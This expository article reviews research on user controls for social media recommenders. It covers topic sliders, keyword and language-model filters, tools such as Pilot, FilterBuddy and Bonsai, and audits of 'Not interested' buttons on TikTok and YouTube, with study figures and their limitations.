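1. Create a large number of new accounts in the same country and have each watch the same mixture of food, sport and pet videos for several days. Every account then has some food videos to lose and room to gain more.
2. Randomly divide the accounts into three groups. One moves the food slider to its highest level and one to its lowest. The third opens the settings page and leaves without changing anything.
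3. Have every account scroll through its feed for two weeks, watching each video for the same length of time whatever its subject. Otherwise the accounts would keep teaching the recommender new preferences.
4. Ask people who don't know which group an account belongs to whether each video is about food.
5. Compare the share of food videos in the three groups, day by day.

*Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes a study that trained accounts on 54 political channels matched by number of followers and likes. The researchers had to replace two channels that disappeared during the experiment. After training, the accounts scrolled passively for six days. An audit of topic sliders should probably run longer, since a control that works slowly could appear to have no effect after six days.

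The number of accounts matters more than the number of videos. If food made up 20% of the feed in the untouched group and 15% in the lowest group, researchers would need roughly 900 videos per group for a good chance of detecting the difference, assuming each video was an independent draw. But videos in the same feed are not independent, because an account that starts getting baking videos may keep getting them for days. Collecting 30 videos from each of 100 accounts would therefore be more informative than collecting 1,000 from each of three.

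A second version of the audit would test what happens when a user's behaviour conflicts with the slider setting. Half of the accounts with the lowest food setting would watch every food video to the end, and the other half would skip them. Accounts with untouched sliders would be split the same way. If the slider reduced food videos only on the accounts that skipped them, it would offer little help to people who want to stop watching but find the videos hard to resist, who have the most to gain from such a control.

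This plan would need some changes for Your Algorithm, whose topics differ from one account to another. Researchers could train accounts until "cooking" appeared on the list, remove it from half of them, and record whether the topic came back and how many cooking videos each account received. They could do this in Reels and then check Explore and the main feed, since Instagram claims that one change applies to all three. They could also add an obscure topic the accounts had never watched. If posts about it appeared, the control would have to affect which posts the recommender gathers as candidates, not only how it scores them.

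Only the companies can measure how many people use topic controls. They could also test whether a control leaves people better off by showing a prompt for it to a random selection of users, then surveying everyone a month later, including those who ignored the prompt.

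## Filters that apply a user's rules to each item

TikTok's topic sliders can make a subject rarer but can't remove it. For that, people need a rule filter.

### How a rule filter decides

Each rule has a condition that software can check, such as whether a post contains a certain word, comes from a certain author or gets a high score from a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). An exclude rule removes the items that meet the condition, while an include rule keeps only those items. Gobo's rudeness slider was an exclude rule based on a classifier's toxicity score.

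Keyword rules match words literally. Suppose Mira excludes the word "diet", and her video service looks for that whole word in titles, in upper or lower case. Later she adds "dieting" and "lost".

| Title | Does Mira want it? | Excluding "diet" | Excluding "diet", "dieting" and "lost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-day diet | No | Removed | Removed |
| Dieting without hunger | No | Kept (a miss) | Removed |
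| How I lost 10 kilos by June | No | Kept (a miss) | Removed |
| Japan's Diet passes the budget | Yes | Removed (a false match) | Removed (a false match) |
| How we lost the cup final | Yes | Kept | Removed (a false match) |
| Sourdough for beginners | Yes | Kept | Kept |

Researchers describe these errors with two numbers. Precision is the share of removed items that the user wanted to remove, and recall is the share of unwanted items that the filter removed. Mira's first rule has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3. With three words, recall rises to 1, but the filter removes two videos she wanted, up from one. She will probably notice any unwanted video the filter misses, because it appears in her feed, but she may never find out that the filter removed the videos about the Japanese parliament and the cup final.

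Rules can also conflict. Goyal and colleagues programmed Pilot, the tool for building Bluesky feeds, to apply the exclude rules first and then keep any remaining post that matches at least one include rule. Mira therefore couldn't get the parliament video back by including "Japan", and that rule would also remove everything that doesn't mention Japan. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that handles this case better, because users can attach an exception to a rule. Mira could exclude "diet" except where "Japan" also appears.

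### Adding synonyms and matching meaning

TikTok's keyword filter restricts videos that contain any word the user has listed. In June 2025 TikTok introduced Smart Keyword Filters, an option that uses AI to add similar words to the list. According to Engadget, it might add "renovations" for someone who filters "remodeling". It can also add alternative spellings, such as "c@t" for "cat". The app shows users the added words. TikTok planned to let users deselect individual added words and to double the maximum number of keywords to 200.

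A longer list reduces misses but doesn't remove false matches. If TikTok added "dieting" and "weight loss" to Mira's list, she would still lose the video about Japan's parliament. Each new word can also cause new false matches, so it helps that users can see which words the AI has added.

TikTok reported that people had used its filters on more than 200 million words, but in an announcement dated a day later it reported 190 million uses (TikTok, 2025). Neither figure shows how many people use the filters, because one person can filter many words. If the average user filtered ten, 200 million words would mean 20 million users. The totals also don't show how many unwanted videos the filters missed.

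The second version of Pilot can match meaning instead of words. A language model gives each post up to five short topic labels, and the software compares them with the user's term. If no label is identical to the term, the software converts the term and labels into lists of numbers that represent their meanings and calculates their cosine similarity, which the political news experiment also used to match articles to readers. An include rule requires a similarity of at least 0.45 and an exclude rule at least 0.50. The match must also stand out from the term's similarity to the other labels, by a wider margin for exclude rules. Goyal and colleagues set stricter thresholds for exclude rules because users can see when an include rule is too broad, but may not notice the posts that an overly broad exclude rule removes.

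The parliament video would probably get a label such as "Japanese politics" and stay in Mira's feed, while the one about losing 10 kilos might get "weight loss" and disappear. In a similar case, a Pilot user emptied their feed by excluding a dietary term as a keyword, then got posts back by switching the same rule to topic matching. But topic matching depends on the language model's labels, and if the model mislabels a post, the user can't fix the problem by checking the spelling of a rule.

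### Building feeds with Pilot

In their first study, Goyal and colleagues watched seven people build Bluesky feeds in sessions of about an hour. Participants chose their own topics and the sources from which Pilot collected posts. They could then filter posts by keyword or author, or weight keywords and authors to move matching posts up or down. They could write these rules in a table or create them by clicking a word or an author's name in a post.

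People used filters when they were certain of a preference and weights when it was a matter of degree. One person liked filters because their effect is "binary" and used include rules almost as a search tool. Another mainly used weights, to reduce the risk of missing something.

Participants usually planned their include rules and then experimented with them. One narrowed a science feed with "education", then widened it by adding "student", and found relevant posts they hadn't expected. Participants nearly always wrote exclude rules just after seeing an unwanted post, by clicking the word or author they wanted to exclude. One person excluded "AI" and "GPT" after coming across generative AI content. A filter on a settings page, like TikTok's, is harder to use this way because people have to leave the post and remember which word to block.

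Some preferences were hard to express as keywords. A participant who wanted less politics couldn't think of words that covered it and lowered the priority of certain authors instead. At other times people lacked the information to write a rule. One participant saw a post in a language they couldn't read, guessed which source it came from and removed that source, but nothing changed and they moved on.

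Weights had the additional problem of scale. Some people changed them by one point at a time and others by five or more, and two found it hard to judge how far to go. Pilot's formula helps explain why:

priority = W − g × ln(2 + age in hours)

W is the sum of the weights for the rules a post matches, and g controls how quickly posts sink as they get older. The same weight can have quite different effects depending on g. In the later version's "Balanced" setting, g is 1.8, so a brand-new post that matches no rules scores −1.2 and a day-old one scores −5.9. A weight of +2 raises the older post to −3.9, still below the new one, while +5 raises it to −0.9 and puts it ahead. In the "Timeless" setting, g is only 0.5, and +2 is enough to put the older post ahead.

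All seven participants felt they had more control than on the platforms they normally used, but the sessions were short and an interviewer was present. Some wanted to be able to put the controls away, since they often used social media to relax.

### Comparing three sets of controls

For the second study, Goyal and colleagues expanded Pilot and had ten people try three sets of controls in sessions of about 75 minutes. Two of the ten had also been in the first study. Each set built on the previous one:

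- The basic set had buttons on each post for setting how much similar content to show.
- The middle set added keyword and author filters, an editable list of stored preferences, and a box for typing requests.
- The full set added topic matching, weights, clickable topic labels on posts, explanations of why posts appeared, statistics on what each rule did, and a history for undoing changes.

The researchers prepared five sources for each participant and used the same ranking method throughout, so that the comparison would mainly reflect the controls.

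| Statement | Agreed with basic set | Agreed with middle set | Agreed with full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could predict what a change would do | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| I trusted the tool to interpret my requests | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The controls got in the way of reading | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With only ten people, most of these differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not test them statistically.

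When all the controls were available, participants used them for different purposes. Six set the general direction with the broader controls and then made small corrections while reading. Three reserved filters for things they never wanted to see. Nine still used the buttons on posts, but only four typed a request. Seven expected to use the buttons constantly and open the list of preferences only every week or two.

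Four participants found a smaller set of controls more demanding than a larger one, although Goyal and colleagues had expected more controls to take more effort. Much of the effort came from not knowing whether a change would work. The middle set showed people their rules but not what the rules did. For example, someone who asked for academic papers got a rule for the word "academic", which a post about a paper might not contain. People could check such a rule only by continuing to scroll.

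The full set made some of this easier. One participant saw a post labelled with both Elon Musk and podcasts, and could ask for more of one and less of the other without thinking of a keyword. Another spent longer adjusting the feed but said it felt like less effort "because of how directed I could be". This fits the 2018 Spotify experiment, where having all the controls did not significantly increase effort.

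Participants disagreed about weights. One set a weight without reading the number and thought the system should calibrate it. Another missed having weights, because pressing plus or minus was easier than thinking of a word.

The study doesn't show which set is best, partly because most people preferred whichever of the middle and full sets they tried first. Everyone started with the basic set. Of the five who tried the middle set next, three preferred it to the full set. Of the five who tried the full set next, four preferred it to the middle set.

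Six participants wanted more variety or balance, but no set let them ask for it directly. Each rule is applied to one post at a time, so users can't use rules to request something about the feed as a whole, such as that a tenth of it be unfamiliar.

### Repairing mistakes and cleaning up old rules

Seven participants found that Pilot had inferred the wrong reason for a reaction. One pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and Pilot inferred a dislike of art and design. Users couldn't use the buttons to specify what was wrong with a post.

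Six people discovered by reading the feed that Pilot had changed it in the right direction but by too much. For example, someone who marked a few food posts as preferred got a feed full of them.

To fix such mistakes, five participants edited the stored preferences, four reset the feed or went back to an earlier version, and three told the language model what it had got wrong. Three kept reacting to posts in the hope of correcting the feed, which is the only option with the basic set. Three, possibly including some of the same people, knew how to fix a problem but decided it wasn't worth the trouble. The person whose keyword filter had emptied the feed said they would have "given up" in real life.

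A user's own mistake can also look like a broken control. One participant meant to press "rarely show" on a post but pressed it on the one below. When the unwanted post came back, they said they would tolerate about two more failures before they stopped trying.

Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the maintenance that builds up when stored preferences no longer match what the user wants. Pressing a button takes a second, but each press can add a preference, and preferences that are reasonable on their own can combine badly. One participant expected that their quick reactions would spoil the feed and that they would visit the preference list every couple of days to repair the damage. Another first cleaned up the preferences Pilot had already stored, because adding new ones to bad ones would make things worse. The same person noticed that one filter had matched nothing,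 and said that without this information "you just start piling on filters".

The researchers suggest flagging contradictory rules, merging repeated ones and letting temporary ones expire. These ideas seem sensible, but nobody in the study used Pilot long enough to show how quickly preference debt builds up or how often people would deal with it.

### Labelling examples, writing rules or prompting

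People who struggle to turn a preference into keywords could instead give examples or describe it to a language model. Wang and colleagues compared these three methods with 37 people who had no programming experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants imagined they were YouTube creators whose videos about gun control had gone viral. Each first marked 100 real comments as "Keep" or "Remove", and the researchers later tested that person's filters against these labels. On average, people removed 35 comments. For half of the comments, no more than 75% of participants agreed on whether to keep or remove them, so no single filter would have suited everyone.

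They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in a random order:

- In the labelling tool, they marked more comments, and a statistical model learned from their choices. The tool selected the comments about which the model was least certain.
- In the rule tool, they listed words and phrases, combined them into conditions and could ask for similar phrases or spelling variants.
- In the prompt tool, they described unwanted comments to GPT-4 in their own words and could add examples.

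The table shows the differences between the finished filters. Accuracy is the share of all comments that a filter handled correctly. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Measure | Prompts minus rules | Prompts minus labels | Rules minus labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +0.232* | +0.205* | −0.027 |
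| Precision | −0.023 | +0.074 | +0.097* |
| F1 | +0.105* | +0.141* | +0.036 |
| Accuracy | +0.001 | −0.003 | −0.004 |

Given the difference in recall, a prompt would catch about eight more of a person's 35 unwanted comments than a set of rules would. But accuracy was practically the same, so the prompt would also remove about eight more comments that the person wanted to keep. Prompts are better for people who mainly want to avoid unwanted comments, and less clearly better for people who worry about losing good ones. The participants included both kinds of people, one who said there would always be other posts to read and another who wanted to see even infuriating opinions to avoid an echo chamber.

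People also got results faster with prompts, reaching on average 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, but they improved little after that. Rules kept catching more comments throughout the session, and the gap in F1 between the two methods shrank from 0.155 after five minutes to 0.105 after fifteen. Precision barely improved with either method because people tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing the ones they had.

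People who want to filter out abuse may care more about how much of it they have to read first. Participants reviewed an average of 53 comments with the prompt tool, 127 with the rule tool and 133 with the labelling tool.

Prompts scored better, but participants had no significant overall preference. They found labelling the least frustrating, and it suited people who could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't explain why they didn't want it. Prompts were easiest for clear, general preferences, while rules were easiest for specific subjects. For example, one participant would write a short list of words to avoid news of a bombing that affected them personally.

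Mistakes were also easier to understand with rules than with prompts. The prompt tool removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the person who wrote the prompt could only guess why. Another person pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but GPT-4 still let it through. The experiment used a 2023 version of the model. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones would still be easier to trace with a word list.

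Some participants combined the methods by putting word lists or several examples into their prompts. Newer tools help people write the description. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* (2025) describes one that has users clarify vague requests. Someone who uploads a picture of jewellery, for instance, might be asked whether the filter should cover all jewellery or only certain types.

*Promptimizer* (2025) tested prompt-based filters with YouTube creators, who used them on the comments they received. One creator, whose channel is about natural disasters, made a filter for commenters who push conspiracy theories, which YouTube's built-in tools didn't cover. Creators who didn't plan to keep using the filters usually said they received too few comments to need them.

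### Who does the work

Video creators often depend on filters because they can receive more comments than they can read. *Designing Word Filter Tools for Creator-led Comment Moderation* (Jhaver, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied these filters, which remove comments for every viewer. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, reports in *Tools Against Harassment* that the researchers interviewed 19 creators, one of whom had a list of more than 100 phrases. Three avoided word filters because they expected too many false matches, and twelve wanted to see how many comments each filter caught.

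The researchers then built a tool for YouTube called FilterBuddy. When a creator types a phrase, the tool shows which past comments the phrase would have caught. One woman was considering filtering a swear word until the preview showed that this would catch some amusing comments from a friend. Mira's keyword filter would have been much safer with a preview like this, since she would have seen that it would hide the cup final.

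FilterBuddy also handles spelling variants and lets creators import each other's lists, so they don't have to think up the insults people might use against them. Shared lists can still contain bad rules. One widely used list of obscene words includes terms that LGBTQ people use affirmatively. Eight creators gave positive feedback on FilterBuddy, but this feedback doesn't show how much work it would save over several months. YouTube has since added a tool that groups similar comments so creators can review or delete them together (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering*).

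Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, studied filters that affect only the user's own feed. They had 24 people try a word filter, an on/off switch for toxic posts and two toxicity sliders on a mock feed of 30 tweets. Participants generally understood the word filter but had trouble working out what counted as toxic on the sliders. They also pointed out that a word can be an insult in one community and friendly in another. One felt uncomfortable typing a slur to block it.

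Many users were reluctant to filter strictly in case they missed something. One woman who had received rape threats wanted to keep seeing threatening posts because they could warn her of danger offline.

Participants disagreed about whether it was reasonable to ask them to set up filters. One, who used social media to unwind at lunch, objected to "customizing or engineering" a feed for free. Two thought users deserved payment because their settings also give companies training data. Many others were willing to spend time on filters, since no general policy could match their preferences. Participants may have been more willing than most people because the researchers favoured candidates who knew about such tools or seemed likely to benefit from them.

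Even people who face regular abuse may not use word filters. Most of the disabled people interviewed for *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) had no experience with them. One who had used them said she was "constantly updating" hers with new variations of an abusive phrase.

Most of the 24 participants in the 2023 study thought platforms should at least remove the worst content for everyone. Some noted that children and people with few technical skills may be unable to set up filters. A personal filter also leaves an abusive post visible to everyone else. Jhaver and colleagues cite a survey of 983 US adults in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for dealing with hate speech. *Take the Power Back* (2026) presents the survey as evidence that users prefer personal tools, but sampling error alone could explain such a small majority.

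## Buttons that reject a single recommendation

A "Not interested" button records only that someone rejected one item, not why, so the recommender has to infer which other items the person would reject. A rule filter, by contrast, has an explicit condition, so a user can check which items meet it.

Suppose Mira presses the button on "The ten-day diet". She could have several reasons, and each would require a different change to her feed.

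| Mira's reason | What she would want to stop seeing |
|---|---|
| She has already watched it | That video |
| She dislikes the presenter | Anything from that channel |
| She is tired of diets | Diet videos from any channel |
| She dislikes exaggerated titles | Such titles on any subject |
| She wants something lighter tonight | Nothing, by tomorrow |

Mira gets another diet video if the recommender generalises too little from her rejection, and she may lose cooking videos as well if it generalises too much. Pilot, for instance, wrongly inferred a dislike of art and design from a rejection of posts in a foreign language.

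*CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that lets users correct the interests it has inferred. Users rejected these interests for different reasons. In 41% of rejections, they said they had viewed such content without being interested in it. In 29% the interest had been temporary, and in 21% they had no interest at all. Rejecting a whole interest, as these users did, is easier to interpret than rejecting a single video.

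Rejections are also rare. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of data from 2022 on 27,000 users of the video service Kuaishou. About 29% rejected at least one video, by pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report". These users watched over 7,000 videos each on average, but more than 95% of them rejected fewer than one in 100.

These few presses provide information that viewing time does not. People watched about the same share of a rejected video as of other videos, sometimes to the end. About 8% of the people who rejected something on Kuaishou later saw a video they had already rejected, although the platform could have blocked that exact video without guessing their reasons.

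### "Not interested" compared with skipping on TikTok

People can skip a video they dislike, so the button is only worth pressing if it does more than skipping. In May 2026 Kaplan and colleagues published an audit comparing the two in TikTok's mobile app.

The researchers needed several accounts with the same history for a fair comparison, so they cloned accounts. A program recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok while one account watched and skipped videos, then sent matching data from new accounts that had never played those videos. In a check, the original account and its four clones received similar shares of cooking videos, and considerably larger shares than three accounts with no history.

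The main experiment had three phases:

1. An account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and scrolled through 200 videos in its For You feed. It watched every video on the topic in full and skipped the others within two seconds.
2. Four clones of this account each scrolled through 200 videos. Two skipped everything. The other two watched each video on the topic and then pressed "Not interested".
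3. The clones scrolled through another 200 videos. One of each pair carried on as before, while the other watched every video on the topic without rejecting it.

Kaplan and colleagues ran all three phases five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, with new accounts every time. The program sent each video's description and hashtags to a language model to decide whether the video was on the topic. In a test, the model missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true shares of cooking videos are probably somewhat higher than those published.

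The researchers first ran a smaller test on cooking, and that test also included clones that kept watching cooking videos. Each row of the table combines two clones, with 200 videos per clone.

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share | Reduction compared with watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched them | 122 | 30.5% | |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% | 47.5% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% | 84.4% |

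The share after "Not interested" was not significantly different from the share on accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The two clones received 19 cooking videos between them, so each had to press the button only about ten times. They watched each video before rejecting it, so the button outweighed watching, which normally brings more similar videos. The audit did not test whether skipping a video and also rejecting it would work better.

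The full experiment gave less consistent results. The second and third columns show how common each topic was in the first phase, on the account that watched it and on one that skipped everything. A topic relapsed if a clone that watched it without rejecting it received significantly more of it than the clone that kept skipping or rejecting it.

| Topic | Share when watched | Share when everything skipped | Runs in which "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
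|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Using "Not interested" led to significantly fewer videos on the topic than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs. In the other five, skipping worked about as well. The significance test treats videos in the same feed as independent, so the result of any single run is less certain than it appears, and the pattern across all 15 runs is better evidence.

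Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and 5 of 15 after "Not interested". A relapse would suit someone who has started cooking again, but not someone trying to give up betting. The clones watched every video on the topic that came up, so the test doesn't show whether watching just one would bring the topic back.

The study also doesn't show how long the button's effect lasts if the user then avoids the topic. The clones that stopped pressing it still watched every video on the topic, which could have brought them more of them. A clone that stopped pressing the button and also skipped those videos would show whether the effect fades by itself. Relapses may also have been less common after "Not interested" because those clones saw few videos on the topic and so had few chances to show renewed interest.

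The audit did not test TikTok's Manage Topics sliders, so it doesn't show whether they work better or worse than the button. Many users may not find the button, since it appears only when they hold a finger on a video or open the Share menu.

### Removing a political topic from YouTube

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, describe an earlier audit with a similar design. In August 2022 they had 139 sock-puppet accounts watch 40 videos each, for up to 30 minutes per video. Each account watched videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheists' criticism of religion), the US political left or the US political right. This raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2–11% to 20–37%.

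Each account then used one method for 40 rounds to try to remove the topic. Accounts that acted on recommended videos did so only when the homepage showed one from a channel on the researchers' list for the topic, and otherwise refreshed the page.

| Action | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage | Topics with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% | 4 of 4 |
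| Deleting a watched video from the history | −77% | 3 of 4 |
| Pressing "Don't recommend channel" on a recommended video | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Disliking a watched video | −45% | 2 of 4 |
| Watching politically neutral news | −38% | 2 of 4 |
| Opening a recommended video and disliking it | −30% | 2 of 4 |
| Only refreshing the homepage | +32% | 0 of 4 |

The exact percentages are uncertain because each combination of topic and action normally had only five accounts, or 50 recommendations. When the topic was the political left, for example, "Not interested" reduced unwanted videos from 14 to 5.

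In the audit, YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button worked much like a rule filter for one author, while "Not interested" affected the whole topic. After the accounts had used "Don't recommend channel", the rejected channels supplied at most 2% of the homepage, but other channels on the same topic still supplied between 16% and 24%. After the accounts had used "Not interested", those other channels supplied at most 10%.

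No action significantly reduced the unwanted topic in the recommendations beside a playing video. This was a hard test, because Liu and colleagues always collected these recommendations while a video on that topic was playing. According to YouTube, it chooses what to play next mainly based on the current video, but chooses homepage recommendations mainly based on watch history. Someone who has cleared a topic from the homepage could therefore see plenty of it again after opening one video about it.

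The researchers also surveyed 300 US adults who used YouTube to find out whether they knew about these controls. They excluded those who failed an attention check, leaving 274, and weighted the answers by age and gender to represent adult YouTube users in the US.

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
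| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Deleting from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations. The ratings come only from those who had used it to deal with such recommendations.

So 44% of users did not know about "Not interested", the button that worked best in the audit, although most people who knew about it and needed it had used it. Users rated "Don't recommend channel" more highly, the opposite of the audit's result. They may find the channel button easier to judge because they can see whether a rejected channel comes back. A topic's drop from three videos in ten to one in thirty is harder to notice.

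### Mozilla's experiment with real users

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested the same four controls on the real accounts of 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022 (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022, *Does This Button Work?*).

The volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four of them, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. The fifth group was a placebo control whose button did nothing, and the sixth had no button.

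Altogether, 6,147 people rejected 30,314 videos. Research assistants compared some of the rejected videos with ones that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and marked a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. In an example from Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, someone rejected a video listing scary twist endings in horror films, and YouTube later recommended a list of scary opening scenes from the same channel.

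The table combines the rates that Tubefilter (2022) published with the reductions that Mozilla reported.

| What the button sent | Bad recommendations among the pairs checked | Share of bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

For most of the study, the assistants checked pairs that a statistical model had selected to cover a wide range of similarity, so these rates do not mean that 39% of anyone's feed was bad. Mozilla also applied a model to all the pairs and estimated a rate of about 2.3% in the placebo group. At that rate, 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations would resemble a given rejected video. If the reductions in the table also apply to ordinary recommendations, "Not interested" would prevent two or three of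 the 23, and "Don't recommend channel" would prevent about ten.

The channel button did not block channels completely. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group and 0.1% in the group whose button rejected the channel. Some participants may have found the channel again through search and watched it, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

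The experiment also showed that convenience affects how often people use these controls. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. People with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people without it. This difference could be due to chance because a few people gave feedback extremely often. Among people who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, a statistically significant difference. The rates in both groups are probably higher than normal, since the volunteers had joined a project about unwanted recommendations.

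### Why the audits and the complaints can both be right

"Not interested" removed 88% of unwanted recommendations in one YouTube study and 11% in another that ended less than two months earlier. Most of Mozilla's participants thought the button had little effect, and one complained that "Eventually it always comes back." The results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

One difference between the two studies is their baselines. On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues found an 84% reduction when they compared rejecting cooking videos with continuing to watch them, and a 70% reduction when they compared it with skipping them. Mozilla's baseline was a group of people whose button did nothing, but who could still skip videos like the ones they had rejected. If skipping improved their recommendations, the 11% measures only what the button added beyond skipping.

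The sock puppets also rejected the same topic repeatedly, while Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each on average, possibly on five different subjects. Repetition seems to matter. The people Li and colleagues interviewed used "Not interested" more than any other form of explicit feedback, and one said they had to keep giving feedback before the recommendations would "gradually adjust".

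The studies also differed in what they counted as unwanted. The puppet audits counted every video on a topic, while Mozilla counted videos that resembled the rejected one. Someone who rejected the list of twist endings because they had already seen it might have enjoyed the list of opening scenes, which Mozilla counted as bad. Mozilla acknowledged that one press shouldn't necessarily suppress a whole topic. On the other hand, if Mira rejects diet videos because of their exaggerated titles, an audit could record a large drop in diet videos while her feed fills up with football videos that have exaggerated titles.

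Users may also expect the unwanted videos to disappear completely. After the 84% reduction, the TikTok accounts still received nine or ten cooking videos in every 200. That may not bother someone bored with recipes, but it could be too many for someone recovering from an eating disorder. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers.

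Finally, real accounts have much longer histories. Ten rejections are a lot for a puppet that has scrolled through a few hundred videos, but very few for someone who has watched thousands a month for years. Real users also keep watching related videos, and the relapse test suggests that this can undo the button's effect once they stop pressing it. Kaplan and colleagues say their results do not contradict users who saw no improvement.

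An experiment on long-standing accounts could show which of these differences matters most. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to reject a topic once, five times or twenty times, then ask them which later recommendations they did not want.

### Asking for the reason

A service can reduce the guesswork by asking people why they rejected a recommendation. According to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, anyone who marks a video "Not interested" can select "Tell us why" and answer that they have already watched it or don't like it. The first answer would keep Mira from losing other diet videos by mistake. If she chose the second, YouTube would still have to guess whether she objects to the presenter, the subject or the title.

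YouTube has since changed the controls on Shorts, its short videos. In December 2025 it was testing a single option that combined "Dislike" and "Not interested", Android Authority reported in *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025). On 25 June 2026 it announced that it would remove the dislike button from Shorts and keep "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel". YouTube explained that a dislike could mean anything from "poor audio quality" to "not my cup of tea". According to PPC Land, longer videos still have a dislike button, and YouTube will now ask Shorts viewers who choose "Not interested" for specific reasons.

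The prompt should help clarify people's reasons if they answer it. But the remaining controls are in a menu, and Mozilla's experiment suggests that people give less feedback when it takes more clicks. The loss of feedback may be small, though. In Liu and colleagues' survey, only 38% of people who knew about the dislike button and had received unwanted recommendations had used it to get rid of them. YouTube said its own experiments showed that the simpler controls made it easier to give specific feedback, but its announcement did not give the experiments' size or length.

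## Written requests turned into rules and weights

In a written request such as "more local news, less outrage", users can say what they object to, which they can't do by pressing "Not interested". The request also applies to posts they haven't seen yet. But recommenders sort items by numbers, so software has to translate the request first. It can turn the request into sources and rules, score each item against it, or ask users questions to find out what they left out.

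Instagram already lets users enter topics in their own words, but a topic like "running" is much easier to turn into rules and weights than a request like "less outrage". Most systems that handle whole sentences are research prototypes, and all of them rely on language models.

### Compiling a request into sources and rules

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a tool that builds Bluesky feeds from written descriptions. Schwarz (2026), in *What happens when social media users take back control?*, gives the example of someone who wants funny posts about dogs and updates on the football club Arsenal, but nothing distressing or political. Bonsai handles such a request in four steps:

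1. A language model suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds. It also splits the description into subjects to include and subjects to limit.
2. The software collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days, and then checks for new posts every half hour.
3. A language model gives each post a relevance score from 0 to 10. Strongly preferred posts get 8 to 10, posts to show less often get 1 or 2, and posts never to show get 0 and disappear.
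4. The software ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings using weights from a preset such as "Fresh" or "Trending".

If a user asks for "more local news, less outrage", the language model might suggest the town's newspaper and a search for the town's name. It might then mark local news as "strongly preferred" and angry posts as "shown less often". The user can edit all of this before the feed appears. But both instructions apply to an angry post about local rubbish collection, and the model has to prioritize one.

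In the summer of 2025, 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days. They created 36 feeds, and the median participant loaded them 68 times a week. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Bonsai is better than other ways of building a feed.

Seven people rated posts from 14 of the feeds against the written instructions. They considered 70% of the posts relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% so far off that Bonsai should have excluded them. These ratings don't show whether the instructions accurately described what the user wanted.

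Participants found it easy to get started with Bonsai. One experienced feed builder said it produced in five minutes what would have taken hours with other tools. Another could finally see researchers' posts about their work without their posts about politics, after muting 30 keywords had failed to do this. A third enjoyed liking posts without worrying that each like would change the feed.

Improving a feed took more work. Four people put in a lot of effort and thought it was worthwhile. Five made minimal edits and decided that more would not be worth the effort. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another.

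One of the six had asked for more people from their own area. Bonsai had no data on where accounts or posts came from, but it still suggested content as if it could meet the request. When a keyword filter matches nothing, the empty feed shows the user that it failed, but a language model can produce a plausible feed that ignores part of the request. Bonsai used GPT-4o. A newer model would probably misread fewer requests, but it would still lack the location data.

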